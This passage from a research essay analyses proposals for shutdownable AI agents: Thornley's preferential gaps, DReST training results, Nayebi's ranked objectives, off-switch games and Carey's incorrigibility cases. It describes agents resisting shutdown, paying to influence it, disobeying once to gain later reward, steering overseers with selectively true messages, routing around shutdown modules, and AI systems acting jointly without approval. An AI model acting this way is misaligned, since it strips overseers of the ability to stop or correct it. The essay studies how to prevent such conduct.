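This may sound dangerous, because an agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would often resist. Thornley replies that a competent agent gives some probability to both early and late shutdown, whatever it does. Resisting and allowing shutdown are then lotteries over the same possible run lengths, with different probabilities, and POST permits preferences between such lotteries.

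To work out what those preferences would be, Thornley imagines an ice cream shop where a wheel decides your flavour and you have no favourite. The server offers to tilt the wheel towards one flavour for a dollar. You would refuse, because you would be paying to make some outcomes likelier without preferring them to the others. He expects competent agents to behave the same way. Together with POST and a few conditions on how preferences extend to lotteries, this implies *Neutrality*, which means the agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability between lengths.

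In one of his examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can give up one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths, so it allows shutdown.

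Neutrality doesn't determine which action to choose when one action is better at some lengths and another is better at others. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, under which the agent adds up each action's expected utility at each length, without weighting the lengths by their probability. Taking the dollar totals 1 + 1 = 2 and investing totals 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

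The sum makes sense only if utilities at different lengths share a scale. Thornley proposes to create that scale through training. If the agent is indifferent between a 50% chance of early shutdown with $1 earned and a 50% chance of late shutdown with $1 earned, a dollar counts equally at both lengths.

### The reward scheme and its two measures

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward scheme for training agents to satisfy POST. They call it DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays many rounds in environments that look identical to it, and each round earns

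λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the round number, n is how many times the agent chose the same length in earlier rounds, and k is the number of lengths available. The agent's score is c, and m is the best possible score for the length it chose. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, so repeating a length lowers the reward.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two trajectory lengths, and the agent always gets the best score for the length it picks. It earns 1 in the first round. In the second it earns 0.949 if it repeats the length and 1.054 if it switches. An agent that always picks the long trajectory earns 1.949 over the two rounds, while one that tosses a coin earns 2.001 on average. Switching every time would earn more, but the agent can't tell which round it is in, so it does best by randomising.

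Dividing by m also gives an agent that collects every available coin the same basic reward for either trajectory, even if the long one offers ten coins and the short one offers two.

Two scores measure what the agent learns. The *Neutrality score* (distinct from the Neutrality condition) is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. The *Usefulness score* divides the agent's average result at each length by the best possible result at that length, then averages these fractions, weighted by how often the agent picks each length.

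### What the training achieved

Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents in gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. Each board has a button that delays shutdown. These agents learned to score well on both measures, but they stored a separate entry for every situation, so they couldn't apply what they had learned to new boards.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used neural networks, which can, and also fine-tuned language models. In October 2026 they corrected the work after finding that the order of the options in their prompts had partly produced some of the language-model results. The corrected version of *Towards shutdownable agents* gives these scores on boards that the agents hadn't seen in training, for two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C:

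| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The higher Usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. Agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training boards, and the researchers suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those boards. The agents' choices were further from an even split than the Neutrality scores make them look. An agent that picked one length 79% of the time on every board would score about 0.74.

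The language models were Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b. In one training prompt, a model could choose a data analysis scoring 5 or 3 and be shut down after 50,000 steps, or choose one scoring 9 or 7 and be shut down after 100,000 steps. DReST rewarded the models for choosing at random between the analyses scoring 5 and 9. On new kinds of task, the models trained with DReST scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on Neutrality and at least 0.99 on Usefulness. After ordinary fine-tuning, Neutrality scores were at most 0.06.

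A harder test checked whether models trained this way would also refuse to pay for influence over shutdown. In one prompt, a model summarising a legal case had a 65% chance of early shutdown, with a summary scoring 3, and a 35% chance of late shutdown, with one scoring 9. It could spend time on a script that cut the chance of early shutdown to 25% but lowered both scores by 2. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, yet a neutral agent would never write it. A follow-up test used only prompts where the expected gain was small. The table shows how often the models paid:

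| Model | Main test, ordinary fine-tuning | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary fine-tuning | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

Every model moved in the predicted direction, although nobody had trained it on choices of this kind. But on the main test, all four still paid at least about two thirds of the time to influence which option they got, even though they seemed to have no preference between the options. Thornley expects competent agents to avoid this without special training. These models mostly didn't, though more capable ones might.

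DReST might also have made the models more random in general, but the DReST models still took an action at least 94% of the time when it improved the score at some length without lowering it at another, and at most 8% of the time when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. Randomness alone also can't explain why Qwen and Granite, which started well above 50% on the small gains, fell below it. Gemma and gpt-oss stayed above 70%, so this second argument doesn't apply to them. All these results come from choices in written scenarios, where the models had no real shutdown to avoid.

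### Exploitation through a sequence of trades

An agent with gaps in its preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose it holds a short trajectory with three facts. A trader offers a long one with four, then offers a short one with two in exchange for that. The agent has no preference between the options in either trade, so it may accept both. It would then have swapped three facts for two at the same length, a trade it would never have made directly.

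Critics argue that developers will train agents to avoid such losses, and that this training will also remove the gaps in their preferences. Thornley replies that an agent can keep its gaps and avoid the loss by choosing according to a plan, for example by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the short trajectory with three facts would then refuse the short trajectory with two.

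Under this rule, the agent's choices depend on its past as well as its remaining options, which some decision theorists consider irrational. That matters little to an engineer if the agent works. But the reply shows only that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation. Training might teach the agent this rule or fill in the gaps, since either change would prevent exploitation.

Neutrality+ also narrows the problem. It ranks any two lotteries over the same finite set of lengths by adding up each lottery's values at those lengths, so a trader who can offer only such lotteries finds no gaps to exploit. But he can still profit from bets on the time of shutdown. Suppose early shutdown is 99% likely, and he offers the agent a bet that loses $1 if shutdown is early and wins $2 if it is late. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, the agent adds −1 and 2 and accepts, although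 the bet loses 97 cents on average. Audere's condition of sane pure bets forbids accepting such a bet. A neutral agent avoids Audere's contradiction by giving up that condition and keeping something close to weak indifference.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that training for POST makes agents less useful. He describes a gridworld where pressing a delay button extends the agent's run from two steps to five, which lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time.

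Suppose the short trajectory yields 1 coin and the long one yields k, where k is greater than 1. The neutral agent collects (1 + k)/2 coins on average and the ordinary agent collects k. Both have a Usefulness score of 1, because each collects every coin available for the length it chooses.

| Coins on the long trajectory | Ordinary agent | Neutral agent | Coins lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
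| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| 99 | 99 | 50 | 49 | 49% |

The loss is (k − 1)/2 coins, which grows without limit as k increases. As a share of what the ordinary agent collects, it is (k − 1)/(2k), which approaches one half. The value this share approaches depends on the number of lengths. If an agent chose evenly among ten lengths and only the longest offered many coins, the share lost would approach 90%.

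Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who refuses to pay his taxes because he would rather have kept the money whether or not he goes to jail. The man overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that this reasoning goes wrong only because the person prefers one of the outcomes, such as staying out of jail. A POST agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so by its own preferences it makes no mistake.

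This answers the charge that the agent reasons badly, but not the complaint about its performance, because its user does prefer k coins to one. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test.

The gridworld probably overstates the loss in ordinary work. The agent there can decide for certain how long it runs, whereas a deployed agent usually can't, and under Neutrality+ it would still plan ahead. People can also let it run longer when that is worthwhile. But because an agent under Neutrality+ ignores the odds of shutdown, it plans badly when those odds are extreme. If early shutdown were 99% likely, the agent in the investment example would still invest, for an expected return of 3 cents instead of $1.

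Some loss is unavoidable, because an agent that always presses the delay button has the kind of preference that the first theorem shows to be a problem. Thorstad argues more generally that whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely dangerous resistance is, and he finds the existing arguments for its likelihood incomplete.

### Do the gaps have a reason of their own?

Incomplete preferences had defenders long before the shutdown problem, including Robert Aumann, who developed a theory of utility without completeness in 1962. But the usual argument for incompleteness is that some values are hard to compare. This doesn't support preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths, because anyone can compare getting one coin in two steps with getting ninety-nine coins in five.

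The gaps need a different reason, which is that the people responsible for an agent should decide when it stops, so the agent should have no stake in the decision. Someone who had never seen the theorems could accept this. If we also want the agent to care about its work, gaps between lengths follow, as the example of the facts showed. POST therefore passes the reason test, even though Thornley designed it with the theorems in mind. A proposal to put gaps wherever an agent would otherwise interfere would fail the test, because it would identify the problem without explaining it.

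The philosopher Ralf Bader has defended a similar structure in population ethics, where he compares populations only if they have the same number of people. His reasons have nothing to do with shutdown, so the structure isn't unique to this problem. However, those reasons don't apply to artificial agents.

POST does fairly well on the purpose test. Completeness lets an agent compare any two options it faces, and Neutrality+ restores most of those comparisons. But the agent still can't tell when a longer run would be worth having, which is the loss Thorstad identifies.

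### Ways that interference can return

The failure to check for is interference with shutdown. Neutrality rules it out only when interfering has a downside for the agent, and in the setting of the first theorem it has none. Thornley assumes that an agent chooses at random among the options that aren't worse than any other, so a POST agent would sometimes interfere there. Relaxing completeness therefore makes interference occasional rather than reliable, and preventing it entirely requires that interfering have a downside for the agent.

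Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown almost always uses some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. Developers can give the agent a further reason not to resist by training it to dislike interfering with shutdown. In an ordinary agent, this dislike might be too weak to outweigh what it could gain by resisting. A neutral agent sees no benefit in changing when it is shut down, so even a weak dislike can be enough. This seems to me the best feature of the proposal, because it makes use of training that would be unreliable alone.

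An agent can also block shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

A more difficult case arises when the agent treats surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its own power. Suppose it expects that if it resists and keeps running, it will turn out to be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips:

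| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Resist | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Resist is now better at one length, so Neutrality no longer excludes it. If paperclips count equally at both lengths, Neutrality+ requires it. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer to resist feebly. In his example, feeble resistance raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown from 10% to only 10.01%. He also expects the effect to shrink as agents learn how powerful they are. These replies are plausible, but they are predictions about what agents will believe and don't follow from POST.

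The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. POST doesn't prevent this if building them helps the agent at every trajectory length. Thornley points out that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that the agent wouldn't spend resources hiding what it was doing merely to avoid shutdown. It might still do so for other reasons, such as keeping people from dismantling the new agents.

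Similar arguments apply to causing shutdown, which also usually requires giving something up. In the language-model experiments, DReST models gave something up to bring shutdown forward in at most 2.4% of answers.

POST thus passes the vice test only partly. It removes the usual motive for interference but leaves some others.

### The comparison with oligarchies

Weymark showed that if a group ranking may be incomplete but must meet Arrow's other conditions, there is an oligarchy in which each member can veto any comparison. Something similar happens here if we treat each length as a voter. Neutrality ranks one action above another when at least one length favours it and none opposes it. When the lengths disagree, it ranks neither action above the other. Every length therefore has a veto, and in the last paperclip example the long trajectory vetoes Allow.

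Neutrality+ then adds utilities on a common scale, as Sen did to avoid Arrow's theorem. Lionel Robbins's objection to comparing different people's utilities doesn't apply, because the designers are choosing a scale for one agent rather than measuring what anyone feels.

The comparison also fails in other respects. Weymark derives his vetoes from conditions on how a rule treats many profiles of different people's preferences, whereas POST describes a single agent's preferences and assumes the gaps in them. Lengths of time, unlike people, are not owed an equal say, so designers can give some lengths more weight without wronging anyone.

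Incompleteness that weakens a voting rule can be useful in an agent, mainly because of who settles the unranked cases. When oligarchs disagree, the decision may fall to a chair whom the group never meant to give that power. If an agent has no preference about how long it runs, the person with the shutdown button decides, as intended.

### How far the gaps extend and how close training must come

If an agent is to lack every preference between lengths, no condition narrower than POST will do, because any indifference between lengths would break down. But POST also applies to longer runs that people would welcome, and designers might prefer gaps only where a shutdown command causes the difference in length. There is a practical reason for the wider condition, since trainers can easily observe how long an agent runs but would find it harder to judge why it stopped. I would give POST a partial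 pass on the extent test.

The boundary test is harder because Thornley's definition counts any random choice as a lack of preference, so even an agent that picks the longer trajectory 80% of the time counts as lacking one. The results from the language models show that such an agent may still give something up to influence shutdown. Developers therefore can't infer Neutrality from a high Neutrality score and have to test for it directly.

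POST does better on results. It led to the derivation of Neutrality and to a testable prediction, which tests partly supported. The reward also raised Usefulness scores in gridworlds, although nobody had designed it to do so.

The remaining test is achievability, which applies when the relaxed axiom is a prediction about what training will produce. Researchers have produced agents that roughly satisfy POST in gridworlds and in multiple-choice prompts, with little loss on the tasks they measured. Thornley has suggested that POST may be easier to instil than full alignment with human preferences, because it is simple and trainers can reward it accurately. Nobody has yet compared the two experimentally. It is also unknown whether the gaps in an agent's preferences would survive further training for performance, which would reward the agent for running longer whenever longer runs produced better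 work.

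## Judging ranked objectives and restricted situations as ways out

POST changes how an agent compares runs of different lengths, but two other kinds of proposal don't. One ranks the agent's objectives, so that obeying people comes before doing the task. The other guarantees good behaviour only in certain situations, as Black's theorem guarantees a consistent majority only for single-peaked preferences.

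### Five scores in order of priority

Nayebi proved that no single reward makes an agent corrigible across a whole class of environments, and proposes replacing the single reward with five separate scores, or *heads*. In the simplest version, the agent makes one decision. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or wait for a person who will either approve the action or shut the agent down. It also sends the person a message.

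| Head | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off | 7 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise as low as −1 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement in the message is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if there are no side effects, for example on the power supply, otherwise −1 | 3 |
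| Task | Between −1 and 1 | 1 |

The agent adds up the weighted scores, although Nayebi calls the order of the heads lexicographic, which would mean that the agent uses each head only to break ties in the heads above it. The gaps between the weights are large enough for the higher heads to prevail, and the example weights meet the conditions for this. Waiting scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if the agent lies, causes side effects and fails at its task. Acting without permission scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so the best policy always waits. Similar comparisons show that it also tells the truth and avoids side effects, and that it pursues the task only within those limits.

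The result depends on the cap on the task score. If a task were worth 30 and the agent expected the person to refuse permission, waiting would score 7 + 4 = 11. Acting would score 30 − 7 − 5 + 4 − 3 = 19, even after the agent lost points for disabling the switch and causing side effects. An agent with a true lexicographic order would still wait.

The agent can also influence the person without lying because, as Nayebi acknowledges, a true message can leave out crucial information. Among the true messages without side effects, the agent sends the one with the best expected task score. If the task head is wrong about what people want, that message may be the most likely to win approval for a harmful action.

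### Errors and patience

Developers would have to train the heads, and neither the heads nor the agent's planning would be perfect. Nayebi proves that the chance of acting without permission, lying or causing side effects is at most a constant times the total error. With the example weights, the constant is 7/3. If the learned total is never off by more than 0.01, and imperfect planning loses at most 0.01, the total error is 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.05, so the chance of failure is at most about 12%.

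Nayebi's proof assumes a limit on the error in every possible history, although the abstract mentions mean-squared error, which is an average. Developers can measure the average error on test cases, but they can't easily rule out a large error in a situation they haven't tested.

A longer version of the game has many rounds and lets the agent create other agents, which inherit its heads. The proof now works only if the loss from breaking a rule exceeds anything the agent could gain in all later rounds. Let γ be the value to the agent of a reward one step away, relative to the same reward now. Nayebi finds that suitable weights exist if γ is below 1/3, but the proof's conditions seem to require γ below 1/9. The safety margin of the low-impact head must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. That margin is at most the head's own weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight,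 so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1.

Nayebi's guarantee covers only agents with almost no patience, but useful agents need patience, which is why Thornley's third theorem assumed it. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but doesn't work out how to do so without also shrinking the safety margins.

The condition affects whether the agent obeys. Suppose the person will shut the agent down if it waits now, but a single action without permission would remove the person's reason for doing so. If the deference head gives no reward after shutdown, waiting earns 1 in total. Acting earns −1 now and then 1 in every later round, when the agent can wait and receive approval. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, acting earns −1 + 9 = 8 in total, so the agent disobeys once in order to obey more often later. Giving the deference head strict priority over the other heads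 wouldn't prevent this, because the conflict is between that head's own immediate and later rewards. A head that penalised disobedience and gave nothing for waiting would remove this particular incentive.

Nayebi also bounds the gradual loss of human control, which the model measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the agent breaks no rule, the bound allows about a 99% chance that humans lose more than half of that control over ten rounds, so it rules out very little.

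### Putting the shutdown command first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar ranking by considering how to reward an agent for obeying a command to shut down or keep running. They use "non-Archimedean" utilities, which let one value outweigh any number of others, so the agent compares obedience first and considers its tasks only when obedience is equal. With a finite bonus for obedience, a long enough list of tasks would outweigh the bonus. If the bonus were 10 and each task were worth 1, an agent with eleven tasks left would gain by ignoring a shutdown command. An infinite bonus would make every obedient action worth infinity, so the agent couldn't tell a good one from a bad one.

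Their argument doesn't show that every safe design needs such utilities, since a finite bonus is enough when the total value of the tasks has a known limit. Nayebi's capped task score relies on this.

The more serious gap is that Benavoli and colleagues treat the command as given. Obeying an order to stop and obeying an order to continue receive the same top score, so the tasks break the tie. If the agent can influence which order it receives, it will try to get the order to continue. Thorstad's obedient dog has the same problem, since it could learn to eat where nobody is watching.

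Benavoli and colleagues also argue that AI systems must allow for incomplete human preferences. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone torn between a kind answer and a frank one may choose differently on different days, and those choices then look like mistakes. An AI that is certain what this person wants has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. If it knows that one option is worth 10 and the other 0, and the person picks the better one 90% of the time, deferring is worth 9 on average, while choosing the better option itself is worth 10.

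This is a good reason for an AI to record gaps in people's preferences, but not by itself a reason to put gaps in the AI's own. A waiter who knows a customer can't choose between two dishes can still firmly prefer to ask. The case for POST therefore still depends on who should decide when an agent stops.

### An objective as a dictator

We can compare a strict ranking of objectives with Arrow's theorem by treating each head as a voter who ranks the options by score. The agent follows the first head, uses the second to break ties, and so on. This produces a complete and transitive ranking for every profile. If all the heads prefer one option to another, so does the agent. The order of two options depends only on how the heads rank those two. The rule therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. The first head's strict preferences always prevail, so it is a dictator in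 Arrow's formal sense.

Nayebi's weighted sum also uses the sizes of the scores, so it falls outside Arrow's framework. As long as the task score stays within its cap, though, the deference head still determines whether the agent waits.

This dictatorship wrongs nobody, because objectives, unlike people, have no right to a say. But it can still do harm, because the lower heads cannot correct a mistake in the top one. If the deference head is on top and classifies a forged message as a shutdown command, an agent running a hospital's systems will stop, regardless of the other heads' scores.

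Strict priority also causes problems when every head is accurate, because no gain on a lower objective can make up for any loss on a higher one. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above fetching coffee. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot may refuse to drive to the café. If two options differ in risk by even one in a billion, the lower objectives don't affect the choice.

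An obvious repair is to ignore small differences at the top, but this can bring back the cycle. Suppose the agent ignores differences in risk of less than one percentage point:

| Option | Risk of serious harm | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4% | 3 |
| B | 1.8% | 2 |
| C | 1.2% | 1 |

A and B are close in risk, so the agent prefers A to B for its task value. It prefers B to C for the same reason. But A's risk is 1.2 percentage points higher than C's, so it prefers C to A. Rounding each risk to a whole percentage point avoids this cycle, since the rounded risks work like grades. A tiny difference in risk can still decide the choice if the two risks round to different numbers.

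Benavoli and colleagues think that strict priority suits shutdown better than it suits most moral rules, because the shutdown command is fairly clear and people can prepare for its consequences. For example, when an aircraft's autopilot switches off, a qualified pilot can take over. Their argument holds where someone is similarly ready to take over from the system being shut down.

### Deference from uncertainty

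An agent may also defer without a rule requiring it to. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the *off-switch game* in 2017, and *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) restates it. In the game, the agent wants whatever the person wants but is unsure whether an action would help. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for the person to approve the action or shut the agent down.

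Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10, and switching off is worth 0:

| Chance that the action is good | Act | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |

If the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the agent gets the benefit of good actions without the harm of bad ones. If the person sometimes errs, the agent has reason to wait only when it is unsure enough. In the table, an agent facing the fallible person waits when it is 60% confident and acts when it is 90% confident.

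Agrawal and colleagues give the exact limit for a standard case. The agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratically the person chooses. The agent waits if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β), so halving σ cuts the limit to a quarter.

Benavoli and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty in 1,000 simulations. In each, an AI learned a person's utility function from 30 imperfect choices. AIs that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, while those that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. An AI that is certain of what the person wants has no reason to defer if consulting them has even a small downside.

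### When the agent's model is wrong

Uncertainty isn't enough if the agent is uncertain about the wrong things. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines a programming error that reverses a sign in the agent's model of what a person values. One action is worth 2 or −50 to the person, depending on a fact only the person knows, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The faulty agent believes the first action is worth 2 or 54. Both values are above 1, so it takes that action whatever the person advises.

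The error occurs in 10% of cases, and the action is harmful in half of those. A loss of 50 in 5% of cases gives an expected loss of 2.5, while the best possible gain in any case is 2, so no policy the person could follow has a positive expected value. An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent expects to do good by carrying on.

The deference result assumes that the agent draws correct conclusions from what the person does. Carey's faulty agent doesn't, and it assigns zero probability to its own model containing an error. Carey points out that a shutdown button is for cases where everything else has failed, including the agent's model.

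The philosopher Sven Neth, whom Thorstad cites as a critic of the off-switch argument, gave two further reasons for doubt in 2025. An agent might not value learning about people's preferences, and one that does might not be certain to learn their actual preferences. Benavoli and colleagues answer several such objections, for example with a model that allows for people who state the wrong preference by mistake. But they concede that an AI might not update its beliefs as the argument assumes, or might decide not to update them at all, and they leave that problem open.

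Whether a corrigible agent does good also depends on its overseer. Nayebi gives an example in which an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and a careless overseer approves everything. A perfectly corrigible agent then takes the harmful action with the overseer's approval. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi must assume a vigilant overseer, who shuts the agent down whenever continuing looks worse than stopping.

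### Catastrophes and fixed horizons

Thorstad restricts the shutdown problem to cases where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. In those cases, the agent should shut down when asked and should not try to prevent the request. The restricted problem doesn't cover how the agent behaves in harmless cases, such as when it is solving a maths problem. Thorstad proposes this restriction because he is examining arguments that AI poses an existential risk, and an agent resisting shutdown in harmless cases doesn't establish that risk.

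He argues that the request changes what the agent expects. Suppose carrying on is worth 10, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and the agent puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%. Carrying on then has an expected value of about 9. If an urgent request raises the chance to 5%, the value falls to about −40, and the agent prefers to stop. The argument works if the agent cares about the catastrophe and treats the request as evidence of one. Thorstad replies that sceptics need to show why an agent would be so indifferent to people, or so confused about what they want, that an emphatic warning would not change its decision. Carey's sign error is one way this could happen, though it doesn't show how likely such an error is.

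Nayebi instead restricts time, and proposes checking an agent for only a fixed number of steps, which developers can do in a reasonable time by running many simulations. Nayebi sets this limit because no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, we can build an agent that runs it and violates corrigibility when it finishes, but not before. A program that could classify every such agent could also tell whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible.

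The proposed check is weaker than the definition of safety it is meant to test. The definition requires the chance of a violation within the fixed number of steps to be zero. But the check passes an agent if the estimated chance is below one quarter, so an agent that commits a violation in a tenth of its runs would usually pass. A stricter threshold would help with common violations but not much with rare ones, since a thousand simulations would almost certainly miss a violation that occurs once in a million runs.

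### Applying the six tests

| Proposal | Reason | Purpose | Vice | Extent | Boundary | Results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked objectives | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | This suits a clear command with a safe fallback, but trivial losses also take priority. |
| Deference from uncertainty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | This works while the agent is unsure and its model is sound. |
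| Catastrophic cases only | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | – | This covers the worst cases, but the agent may not recognise them. |
| A fixed number of steps | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | This suits short tasks in a known environment, with a stricter check. |

Each of these proposals can be justified by more than the need to escape a shutdown theorem. Factories had emergency stops that override production long before anyone proved such a theorem. A new assistant who is unsure what an employer wants has good reason to ask. Safety rules often concentrate on the worst accidents, and inspectors certify lifts for a limited period.

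Ranked objectives fail the extent test. The reason for them supports giving shutdown commands priority over ordinary tasks, but not giving up any amount of useful work to avoid the smallest side effect. They only partly pass the purpose test, because a single reward makes training simple, whereas five heads each need reliable data.

They also have to pass the achievability test. Nayebi suggests ways to measure each head in a language model but doesn't report training an agent with them. Benavoli and colleagues would build the priority in, because data on people's preferences may not teach it, but they leave the method to future work. Current models don't reliably rank instructions as developers intend. In the shutdown experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message,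 even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

Deference from uncertainty passes the vice test within its domain, because an agent that benefits from human judgment has no motive to avoid it. It fails the purpose test because people also want protection from agents whose models are wrong. Catastrophic cases are marked with a dash because Thorstad restates the problem and doesn't propose a design.

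### Who keeps the agent inside the domain

Someone who runs a vote on a tax rate can check each ballot against a fixed axis. The conditions for deference are much harder to check because they concern an agent's beliefs and a person's judgment, and the agent itself is a poor choice to check them. Carey discusses a proposal in which the agent follows a person's advice for a while, then acts for itself only if its model has predicted that advice well. Suppose the agent represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always recommends the good one, so every prediction appears correct. The agent then starts to act for itself and always takes the bad one.

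The catastrophic restriction has the same weakness. People can observe whether someone has asked for a shutdown, but they may disagree with the agent about whether a catastrophe is coming. If the agent thinks there is no danger, it will treat the request as outside the guarantee. Designers could instead require it to obey every shutdown request, a rule that is wider than Thorstad's reason supports but much easier to check.

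Voters seldom try to make their preferences less single-peaked, but an agent can leave the restricted domain by doing its job. As it learns what people want, it becomes less uncertain, and in the off-switch game it eventually stops waiting for a fallible person. It switches abruptly at a threshold from always waiting to never waiting, whereas a majority ranking usually stays intact when a few voters' preferences aren't single-peaked.

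An agent can also deliberately leave the restricted situations. Carey considers one whose code forces it to obey shutdown commands, which it can receive only in certain states. If the agent has to pass through such a state, the forced obedience works, and the person can get an expected value of 0.9 by advising the safe action and ordering a shutdown if the agent ignores the advice. If there is a way around that state, the faulty agent takes it and the expected value becomes negative again. Rewarding the agent as much for shutting down as it expects to get from carrying on doesn't reliably keep it from avoiding shutdown either. It allows the shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button if it would gain slightly, perhaps by reusing the button's parts.

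Other agents can have the same effect. Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system would wait for human approval if it were alone. If both wait, each gets 6. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both act, each gets 3. A system that expects the other to act does better by acting too, so both may act without approval. Checking each system separately wouldn't reveal this.

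Because the number of steps is fixed, anyone can see when the certificate expires. The developers could renew it, but each new check would have to start from the situation the agent had created by then. The check also covers only the simulated environment, so somebody has to confirm that the real one matches it.

Researchers disagree about how an agent behaves just outside its training. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed in 2023 that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Few of those functions favour shutdown in a new situation where a patient agent could keep returning to many other states. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because current systems learn general features of situations. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Thorstad's objection to the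 assumption is fair, but experiments are needed to show whether obedience to shutdown requests carries over to new situations as well as a rule against theft does.

Carey recommends a small module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system. Its code should be simple enough for developers to verify. They would then have far less to check than the agent's whole model of human values. But even when the agent's reward function is wrong, the agent must have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and nobody can establish that by inspecting the module alone.
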